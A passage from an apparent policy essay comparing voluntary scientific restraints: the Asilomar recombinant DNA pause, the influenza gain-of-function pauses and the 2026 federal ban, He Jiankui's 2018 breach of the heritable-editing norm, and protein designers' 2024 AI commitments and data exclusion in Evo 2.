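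Baltimore also excluded the genetic engineering of human beings. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter insisting on public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. *Asilomar Goes Underground* observes that the participants debated under what conditions the research should proceed, not whether it should.

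The organisers also said little about commercial interests. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter asking others to wait. Yi finds that Berg knew about the application and that most of the field did not learn of it before or during the conference. Cohen said that any profits would go to the university, but most scientists were still deciding whether to accept limits without knowing that two of the people proposing them had a commercial interest in the technique.

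The most damaging charge is that the scientists regulated themselves to stop anyone else from doing it. Their own words are good evidence for this. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers feared "crippling restrictions" if the public debated the matter. At the conference, the biologist Joshua Lederberg worried aloud about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described lawsuits and government inspectors, which Fredrickson writes made the scientists more determined to reach agreement.

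Historians still object to the model of self-regulation that came out of the meeting. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this model is the meeting's real legacy, not any particular rule. In an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the concerns of the world's public seriously.

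### The defenders' reply

Defenders of Asilomar can answer that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants had three and a half days and little evidence, and they nearly failed to agree even on laboratory safety. Diplomats were better placed to act on weapons. An American arms control official told Baltimore soon afterwards that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered new kinds of weapon, and in 1980 its members confirmed that this included weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union ignored the convention, so a paragraph about weapons in the Asilomar statement would probably not have stopped it either.

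The National Library of Medicine's claim that the scientists calmed public fears is weaker, because angry arguments followed the conference. In the summer of 1976, protesters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to do recombinant DNA research, carried a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the work, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. None became law, probably in part because legislators could see that the research was already supervised under NIH rules.

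Events in Cambridge also suggest that the scientists need not have feared outsiders so much. A review board of ordinary citizens spent months writing local rules, and in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, the historian Luis Campos credits those rules with helping to make the city a global centre of biotechnology. NIH also came to accept some of the critics' argument, and in December 1978 it added 14 members to its committee, six of whom were not biologists.

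Defenders' strongest argument is that privately funded scientists followed the rules voluntarily and that NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Cook-Deegan calls this a "remarkable success". Fredrickson cautions against judging the conference by the later absence of disasters or the development of new medicines, which the participants could not have known about.

### Three differences from mirror life

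The 1974 signatories asked for a delay and said what would end it. The 2024 warning has no end date and does not define what evidence would lift it. If scientists kept to the earlier limit partly because they expected it to end soon, their compliance over seven months is weak evidence of how they would behave over 30 years.

The expected benefits also differ. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the technique would "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology", though nobody had yet put it to practical use. Yi describes a 1974 New York Times article suggesting that bacteria might make insulin for diabetics. Each month of delay therefore postponed potentially large benefits. Mirror bacteria promise much less, so giving them up should be easier. But the large expected benefits also gave scientists in 1974 a reason to police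 one another, since a scandal could have deprived them all of a valuable field. Few researchers have as much to lose if mirror bacteria get a bad reputation.

The last difference is that researchers in 1975 could test the danger by doing the experiments that might be hazardous under containment, starting with weakened organisms. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen, and the rules could then loosen. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not accept containment as a reason to make a mirror bacterium, and without one nobody can run the equivalent test. The outcome of the earlier scare is therefore no evidence that this one is exaggerated. Sceptics about mirror bacteria also have to accept a limit that may never be shown to be necessary, whereas sceptics in 1975 could expect results to settle the argument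 within a few years.

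## The pauses in high-risk influenza research, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 influenza researchers began a pause modeled on the earlier one in recombinant DNA research, but they ended it before the underlying dispute was resolved. The US government later stopped similar work twice by withholding funding, in 2014 and 2025.

In these disputes, gain-of-function research means changing a pathogen in ways that make it more harmful or help it spread. The term's literal meaning is much wider. In an FAQ about its 2014 pause, the U.S. Government (2014) applied the term to any change that gives a biological agent "new or enhanced activity". Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that the ambiguity complicated American policy and public debate for a decade.

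### Two papers on bird flu

In late 2011 *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers on H5N1 bird flu from two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research others could misuse, reviewed the papers and worried that the details could help someone cause harm. The board had no legal power over the journals. On 20 December the government, on the board's advice, asked both journals to publish only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

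*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, a 2022 article, notes that scientists had no precedent for withholding the results of an approved, publicly funded project after submission. Some supported the board's request, while others wanted everything published. In March 2012 the board reversed its position and recommended publishing revised versions of both papers in full, by a unanimous vote for one and a vote of 12 to 6 for the other. Both then appeared in full. The affair also showed that the United States had no general policy on research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

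### The researchers' pledge

On 20 January 2012, before the board reversed itself, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the pause covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, including further experiments with the viruses at the centre of the dispute.

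The signatories paused the work as a concession to critics, not because they thought it was too dangerous to do. In CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Fouchier acknowledged that they were worried the government might stop the research, and said, "It's a pity that it has come to this." Within days, according to KFF, Kawaoka published a commentary calling the research urgent and arguing that it would be "irresponsible" not to continue. The mirror-life scientists, in contrast, gave up their plans because they had come to fear the result.

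*Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) lists three aims for the pause: to explain the public health benefits of the work, to describe the safety measures in place, and to give governments and other organisations time to review their policies. None of these aims required anyone to find that the benefits exceeded the risks, and the researchers could achieve the first two alone.

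Sixty days was too short for governments to finish their reviews, so the signatories extended the pause. By October 2012 its leaders were calling for it to end. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming work and others were close. Those conditions were loose enough to let countries set different containment standards. A Dutch advisory commission still considered the second-highest level of laboratory containment, with extra precautions, appropriate for Fouchier's work, while Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people needed the highest level.

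On 23 January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more scientist declared the pause over. Their letter, quoted in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, said its aims "have been met in some countries". Richard Webby, a virologist who had joined the pause, told Live Science for *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* that after so much discussion the pause was no longer needed. The scientists who wished to resume the research thus made the decision without its opponents having any say. Still, the signatories appear to have kept their pledge for about six times as long as they had promised.

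Some researchers still could not resume work when the pledge ended. The signatories recommended resuming only in countries with clear rules, and the United States, the largest funder of influenza research, did not yet have them, as the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* reported. Kawaoka depended on US government money and could not restart until officials had decided which research that money could fund, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013). A colleague with approval and funding from another country could restart without waiting for that decision.

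Four weeks later, on 21 February, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund. A proposal had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and the virus had to be one that could arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers that last requirement the most important. If nature is very unlikely to produce a pathogen, studying it offers little protection, and the main way it could cause an outbreak is by escaping from the research. A mirror bacterium would not meet that requirement either. Reviewers above the funding agency could block a project, but their approval did not oblige the agency to pay for it.

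### The 2014 funding pause

In 2014 American government laboratories reported several safety failures. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated samples of a milder bird flu with H5N1. None of this was gain-of-function research, but it showed that even the government's best laboratories could make mistakes that might also happen in a laboratory working on a potential pandemic virus.

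The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, wanted laboratories to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. Another group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that nobody could accurately weigh its benefits in advance because discoveries are often unexpected.

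On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The U.S. Government (2014) acknowledged that such studies inform preparedness and help develop countermeasures. The pause covered every federal agency, so a researcher refused by one could not get funding from another. An agency head could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

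Researchers without federal money could continue their work during the funding halt. The government asked them to stop voluntarily, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*, but had no grants to withdraw if they refused. The 2012 pledge, by contrast, covered its signatories wherever they worked and whoever funded them, but not scientists who hadn't signed.

The funding pause had no end date and was to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Before adopting one, the government held a long consultation, with two National Academies symposia, a risk-benefit analysis by the contractor Gryphon Scientific, and recommendations from the biosecurity board. Scientists who wanted to resume the research could make their case during the consultation,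 but federal officials decided the outcome.

The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own review framework that December. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then lifted the pause and added an extra review for risky proposals, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. The pause had lasted 38 months. Gryphon had delivered its analysis, the kind of assessment the Cambridge Working Group had asked for, in April 2016, so researchers spent about 20 of those months waiting for officials to agree on a policy.

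### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy for dual-use research and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Epstein criticises it for dropping the requirement that the pathogen could plausibly arise without the research. Like the policies before it, the 2024 policy applied only to government-funded work.

The 2024 policy did not last long. In a January 2025 notice, NIH explained how it would apply the new rules, which West and Bohn (2025) set out for university administrators in *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*. In May President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", and on 7 May NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the January notice and barred new applications for such work. In June NIH announced that it would terminate or suspend existing support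 and accept no requests for exceptions. Grantees had 13 days to report any further projects that might meet the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), turns what had been a pause into a standing ban on federal funding. The ban covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. It includes the creation of mirror organisms, so the government will no longer fund work like the 2019 mirror-cell project it supported. A new body reviews projects that might fall under the ban to determine whether they do. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding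 and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

Privately funded research remains legal, but a university that receives federal life-sciences funding must report any such work it does with other funds. Stopping privately funded work altogether would take legislation, according to the policy.

Work done only on computers is also outside the ban, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor AI in biology instead. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. That is a reasonable place to draw the line because making an organism is easy to recognise. But by then the design already exists, and someone without federal funding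 could use it.

The 2025 suspension ends only when agencies have published guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives them 120 days, until 17 November, to publish the guidance and 90 days to set up the review body. The policy itself gives 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another. The White House has final clearance of all the plans. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, included other NIH notices from that month but no guidance on this policy, and still listed the suspended research as paused. Projects that turn out to meet the definition will be banned when the suspension ends.

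### What the pauses cost and what they changed

Kawaoka argued in 2013 that his research would lead to better surveillance and vaccines, and that "the greater risk is not doing research". *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, a 2021 article, explains that both laboratories were looking for genetic warning signs that health agencies could watch for in circulating viruses. If such signs are reliable, a year's delay in the research could matter a great deal when a dangerous strain appears. But the arguments for continuing the research and for stopping it both depend on forecasts, and its benefits are as uncertain as the risk of accidents and misuse.

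The evidence of harm is more concrete for the latest suspension. About half of the roughly 40 projects stopped in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and officials also halted some antibody studies, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The microbiologists' society ASM warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the new policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had called the 2014 pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, thinks the 2026 policy could prove too strict or too lax. These complaints are mostly about how broad and vague the recent rules are, so they are weak evidence against the much narrower pause of 2012.

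Other critics say the pauses changed too little. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, draws on emails the group obtained about an informal committee of NIH scientists who decided which projects the 2014 pause covered. By the group's account, the committee's members had doubts in 2016 about a proposal for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan but let it through without deeper checks. An advocacy group's reading of emails needs some caution, but a pause certainly depends on who decides what it covers. The 2012 pledge had a different weakness, which was that it stopped new experiments but not the publication of the papers that had caused the alarm.

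The pledge gave NIH time to make rules. In a statement on the end of the pledge, Collins and Fauci, who headed NIH and its infectious disease institute, thanked the researchers for allowing "thoughtful consideration" of the work. NIH used part of that time to draft the 2013 framework and discuss it with influenza researchers. Epstein finds that this framework became the basis for later American policies on enhanced pandemic viruses, up to 2024. The pause probably did more for oversight than for laboratory safety during the year it lasted.

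### Who decides that a pause is over

All three pauses had criteria for ending, which Alta Charo wants in any moratorium, but it also matters who applies them. In 2012 the people who wanted to resume the experiments made that decision. They understood the work better than almost anyone, but their careers were at stake, and their decision was unlikely to reassure those who had doubted them from the beginning. In 2014 and 2025 officials decided instead. They had no experiments waiting, so they had little to lose from delay.

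An independent reviewer might avoid both problems. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create a separate agency that would review risky projects before any federal department funded them. The review body in the 2026 policy is a partial step toward this, since its members must have no conflicts of interest and should normally answer within 90 days. But it advises on individual projects and has no power to end the suspension.

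A pause also needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides whether to extend it. The 2012 pledge would have lapsed after 60 days unless its signatories renewed it, while the government's pauses continued until officials acted. Automatic expiry makes scientists more willing to sign, and it is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected. Where the harm would be permanent, a limit that continues is safer, like the one in the 2024 mirror-life warning. But that warning does not say who decides whether the evidence meets its condition for reversal, so a scientist who thought it did would have to persuade the whole field or, like the influenza researchers, decide alone.

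## The limit on heritable human genome editing and its breach in 2018

The pauses in recombinant DNA and influenza research began with signed letters, and as far as anyone knows the signatories kept their word. The limit on heritable genome editing was a looser norm that almost everyone in the field accepted. The scientist He Jiankui broke it in 2018, although he had endorsed it in writing.

### Heritable and non-heritable editing

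Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. Most medical editing alters somatic cells, such as those of the blood or liver, which play no part in reproduction, so the patient's children don't inherit the change. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that American regulators approved in 2023, works this way. A change to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the child's own eggs or sperm, and so can pass to later generations. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) uses "heritable editing" only for cases where someone transfers an edited embryo to a womb to start a pregnancy, which excludes embryos that a laboratory edits and then discards.

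Evans and colleagues cite this line as an example of an effective barrier. The difference between treating a living person and altering that person's descendants is easy to understand, and starting a pregnancy is a single, definite act.

Scientists who respect the limit also give up little medical benefit for now. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 19 disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to couples whose every embryo would inherit the disease. Such couples are more numerous elsewhere, and perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa would pass sickle cell disease to every embryo.

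### The norm before 2018

In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee, which included Paul Berg. Both had helped to run Asilomar 40 years earlier. The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible to proceed" with heritable editing until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" for the proposed use. It supported laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used them to establish a pregnancy.

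The committee wanted regular reviews of the limit and an international forum to discuss it, but gave nobody the authority to decide when the two conditions had been met. The 2024 warning about mirror life also gives nobody the authority to decide when its limit could be lifted.

Scientists had already broken a stricter limit that year, when Huang Junjiu of Sun Yat-sen University in China edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. According to Zou and colleagues, *Nature* and *Science* initially rejected his paper, and most Western scientists disapproved of the work. Within five years other laboratories had published more than ten papers on editing human embryos, eggs or sperm, and the controversy had faded in many countries. Most scientists had moved the limit they defended from editing an embryo to starting a pregnancy with an edited one.

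### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a researcher and entrepreneur at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui secretly assembled a team from June 2016, and from March 2017 used forged ethics approvals to recruit eight couples in which the man had HIV (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *Making sense of it all*). Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team arranged for other people to take the blood tests. The consent form described the project as "AIDS Vaccine Research".

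The team wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by altering a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The children did not need this protection, because the team also washed the father's sperm before fertilisation, which effectively prevents infection. The editing did not produce the intended change in either of the twin girls born in 2018, and there were unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

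He Jiankui announced the births on YouTube on 25 November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, and told the summit that another woman was pregnant. That third child was born later. Weeks before starting the experiment, he had written that going ahead without resolving the safety issues would be "extremely irresponsible". A public pledge probably would not have stopped him, since he would have been as willing to sign one as he was to write that warning.

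### The people who knew

He Jiankui had told many people about the work, most of them outside China. Some responded positively and others negatively, but none alerted the wider scientific community or the public. Chen and colleagues argue that disclosure might have prevented the twins' birth or, if made later, the third child's. They have good reason to think so, because the experiment ended as soon as it became public.

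The people who kept quiet had reasons to do so, since scientists normally treat private correspondence as confidential and someone who exposes a colleague may lose collaborators. They also had no obvious body to tell about an experiment in another country. Chen and colleagues reply that professional codes oblige scientists to report serious misconduct even when doing so may harm them, and that those who stayed silent were to some degree complicit. It is still unclear how much support He Jiankui had from other scientists and from institutions, according to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*.

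In 2021 WHO proposed a confidential way to report such work, as part of a framework it planned to review after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that no review had appeared by the end of 2025.

The silence weakens the hope that colleagues would expose an academic project to build a mirror organism. Colleagues noticed the genome-editing project, and some objected, but only in private. Scientists might, however, speak up sooner about a danger to the whole world than about one to a few children.

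### Punishment and the calls for a moratorium

Condemnation came within days. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) describes an open statement in which 122 Chinese scientists called the experiment a major blow to the image of Chinese life sciences. He Jiankui's university joined the criticism. The website of the *People's Daily*, a leading official newspaper, first celebrated a "historical breakthrough" but quickly deleted the story.

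The Guangdong investigators had reported their findings by 21 January 2019. On 30 December that year, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It gave two collaborators lighter sentences.

The court convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime that covered what they had done. Ethical principles from 2003 ruled out implanting an edited embryo, but they were not binding and carried no penalty. China made implanting edited embryos a crime only in December 2020, after the principles had been broken.

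Within days of the breach, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit reaffirmed the limit and began to plan for its end. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they judged the risks still too great for clinical trials, but added that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a firmer commitment in *Adopt moratorium on heritable genome*, published in *Nature*. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, pioneers of CRISPR, the tool that made editing cheap and fairly precise. They wanted an international agreement not to approve heritable editing unless certain conditions were met, but did not seek a permanent ban, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human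 germline*. They exempted laboratory research and the treatment of somatic cells. The director of NIH backed them, but stem cell scientists were divided. A WHO committee that month called it irresponsible for anyone to proceed with heritable editing but did not recommend a moratorium, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The society still forbids the practice but now presents the ban as temporary.

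The next major call came in May 2025, when three organisations that represent developers of cell and gene therapies asked for a ten-year worldwide halt to heritable human genome editing, in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They also wanted stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restrictions on access to the necessary equipment and materials. Unlike the earlier statements, these measures could hinder someone who did not care what colleagues thought.

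The three organisations also had an interest in restraint because their members develop somatic treatments. The organisations warned that premature heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. A similar concern helped to sustain the recombinant DNA pause. This concern gives a profession a good reason to police its members, but it has less influence on a start-up whose only product is heritable editing.

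### Companies and the law in late 2026

Such start-ups appeared within months. In August 2025 NPR (2025) reported on the first company to announce publicly that it aimed to create gene-edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie had named it Manhattan Project, later changed to Manhattan Genomics. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, had similar plans. A third, Preventive, emerged in October with $30 million from investors who included the chief executives of Coinbase and OpenAI. In November the three organisations behind the ten-year call repeated their position, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cited news of "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice.

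Two of the companies have since closed. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Bootstrap Bio ran out of money and that Manhattan Genomics ended in a dispute between its founders. The norm may have discouraged investors, but the closures are otherwise not evidence that it worked. Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026 and promised that it would work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York.

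No company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but several people in the field have considered ways around the American restrictions. According to Undark, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, raised the possibility of implanting embryos abroad in a talk and said this might take 12 to 24 months with enough money. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of heritable editing.

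Commercial demand may also exceed the medical need. Berry told the same audience that preventing disease this way had little benefit, and that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby". Experts doubt that editing could produce one, since a great many genes and the environment all influence intelligence, but customers might still pay for the attempt. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

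The technical obstacles are shrinking too. Zimmer (2026) reported in June that Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University had edited early human embryos with unprecedented accuracy. Egli called for a public conversation about whether to use the technique. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes Krishanu Saha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who was not involved, as saying that the result "does not establish genome-wide safety or clinical readiness". An embryo's cells may still end up with different edits, and a clinic can safely test only a few cells before a pregnancy.

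American law on heritable genome editing is fragile because it depends on a provision that Congress must renew each year. For about a decade, Congress has attached this provision, roughly 100 words long, to the annual bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* explains that the latest version bars the agency from spending money to receive an application for research on embryos with heritable modifications, and prevents any such application from taking effect. Because a clinical trial needs the agency's clearance, the provision effectively bans such trials.

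But the provision lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee chairman left it out of a draft bill and then agreed to restore it, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). On 4 June 2026 the House narrowly passed the spending bill for fiscal 2027, according to Heller (2026), *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with ‘modest’ cuts*. The House version keeps the provision, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies* summary. In late September, Stein described making gene-edited babies as still illegal.

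Elsewhere, laws vary by country. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. China's national guidelines of July 2024 again describe any clinical research on it as irresponsible. No treaty binds the countries that lack a clear policy. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still asking for enforceable international standards, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

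Some owners of the technology also restrict its use through licences. The Broad Institute, which licenses several CRISPR tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. Non-profit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research, so the prohibition restrains companies more than universities.

### Whether the line has held for 50 years

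Evans and colleagues write that the barrier between somatic and germline editing "has held, famously, for 50 years". Taken literally, the claim is false, because three children are known to have been born from embryos edited by He Jiankui, whom the essay does not mention.

Fifty years also overstates how long scientists refrained from something they could do, because for most of that time they had no practical way to edit an embryo precisely. CRISPR editing dates from 2012, and the first known breach came about six years later.

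The claim is more accurate if it means that people still accept and follow the limit. After the breach, governments tightened their rules and scientific bodies repeated their opposition. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness but did not get his government's approval, and Zou and colleagues report that he had not gone ahead. In April 2026, more than seven years after the announcement, WIRED counted only three known gene-edited children.

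The norm is not the only reason for that. The technique remains unsafe, few couples need it, and He Jiankui's prison sentence showed that anyone who repeated his work could be imprisoned too. The count also depends on people disclosing what they have done. The world heard about the twins because He Jiankui wanted it to, and a clinic that kept its work secret might never be counted.

### Surviving a breach and preventing one

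The norm against heritable editing did not prevent the 2018 breach, but it survived, and for this technology that matters a great deal. The experiment wronged three children and their parents, and the children may pass altered genes to their descendants. But the edits cannot spread to strangers as an infection does. Each further case requires someone to edit another embryo and start another pregnancy, so a community that reacts strongly to the first case can still prevent almost all the harm that widespread use would cause.

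Harm from heritable editing could spread beyond the people first edited, and the 2015 summit committee warned that altered genes would be hard to remove once they had entered the population. But the genes would spread over generations, which leaves time to study the families and correct the rules.

A mirror bacterium that could live outdoors would reproduce without further human decisions. If the 2024 warning is right about the danger, one breach could do most of the damage, and neither condemnation within days nor a prison sentence within 13 months would undo it. A norm against mirror organisms therefore has to prevent the first breach. AI-enabled biodesign carries both limited and self-spreading dangers, since a toxin harms only the people exposed to it, while a new pathogen might spread around the world.

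He Jiankui began to assemble a team in June 2016, 29 months before the announcement. To prevent a similar breach, someone would have to act during that kind of interval. The ethics review failed because of forged papers, which an official might have caught by checking with the hospital that supposedly issued them. The people who knew the truth had no designated place to report it. Both weaknesses are easier to fix than a scientist's ambition, and fixing them does not require predicting who will attempt the next breach.

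## Pledges and safeguards by developers of biological AI models

Nine months before the mirror-life warning, a group of protein designers published ten voluntary commitments on how they would develop and use AI. Some developers have gone further by excluding hazardous data from model training or restricting who may use their models. Surveys suggest that few biological design tools have any such safeguard.

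### The commitments of March 2024

The commitments grew out of a meeting that David Baker's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. Ian Haydon, who helped prepare the text, told GeekWire (2024) that the Asilomar conference was the meeting's "explicit model". However, the protein designers did not pause any of their work, whereas the biologists had paused the experiments that worried them most before they went to Asilomar.

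*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) had 186 signatories by April 2025. Only researchers who develop such tools may sign, though anyone can join a separate list of supporters. The signatories include Baker, the geneticist George Church and scientists at Microsoft, Merck and Moderna. They speak for themselves, not their employers, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). Google DeepMind's researchers did not sign at first, but two had by April 2025. Only six signatories work in China, although Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of models released since September 2024, found that China and the United States together produce most biological AI models.

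Most of the ten promises are about how to continue the work carefully. Signatories agree to avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse, to help during disease outbreaks, and to communicate the benefits and risks of their work. They promise to test their own software for dangers, improve testing methods, and review the risks at regular, secure meetings. They also agree to report worrying research, to revise the commitments when necessary, to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to help improve that screening.

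The promise about buying DNA is the easiest to check, because a laboratory's invoices would show whether it complied. It is also well justified, since a designed protein cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. The promise to report concerning research addresses one of the weaknesses that let He Jiankui's experiment go ahead, which was that people who knew about it told nobody who could stop it. But the commitments mention only "appropriate authorities", and a signatory worried about a colleague abroad might not know who those authorities are.

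### Omissions and evidence of compliance

The commitments do not name any model, dataset or design that signatories must not create. Developers decide for themselves whether a risk is "meaningful", and they may carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them". The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce anything. The commitments on testing mention only protein design software, so, read literally, they do not cover models that design whole genomes.

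*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the commitments contained many principles but few concrete actions. It also suggested that they might prevent onerous regulation, which many scientists at Asilomar had also wanted to avoid.

The signatories' community seems to have kept the promise to meet. Protein designers discussed biosecurity at conferences in Washington in August 2024 and Copenhagen in November, and surveyed their colleagues. They used the survey results in a public comment on the safety of biological and chemical AI models, which Rosetta Commons (2025) describes. A meeting in January 2025 led to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, which recommends improving DNA screening for AI-designed sequences, assessing the risks and benefits of design tools, and keeping scientists and policymakers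 talking to each other.

There is much less evidence about the other promises. Nobody appears to have published data on how many signatories test their software or check their DNA suppliers. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes reporting and buying screened DNA as obligations, but gives no figures on whether signatories meet them. Nobody is responsible for looking for breaches, so the lack of known ones is weak evidence that signatories are complying.

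The indirect evidence is discouraging. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment before release for only 2.5% of the 1,196 models in its survey, and tests for dangerous abilities for 2.3%. Most of those were general-purpose models, not specialised tools. These figures cover the whole field, not just signatories, and some developers may have assessed their models without saying so. But the commitments suggest disclosing risks when publishing software, so a signatory who kept an assessment private would not be fully following them.

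### Data exclusion and Evo 2

Data exclusion means leaving hazardous biological data out of a model's training set. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

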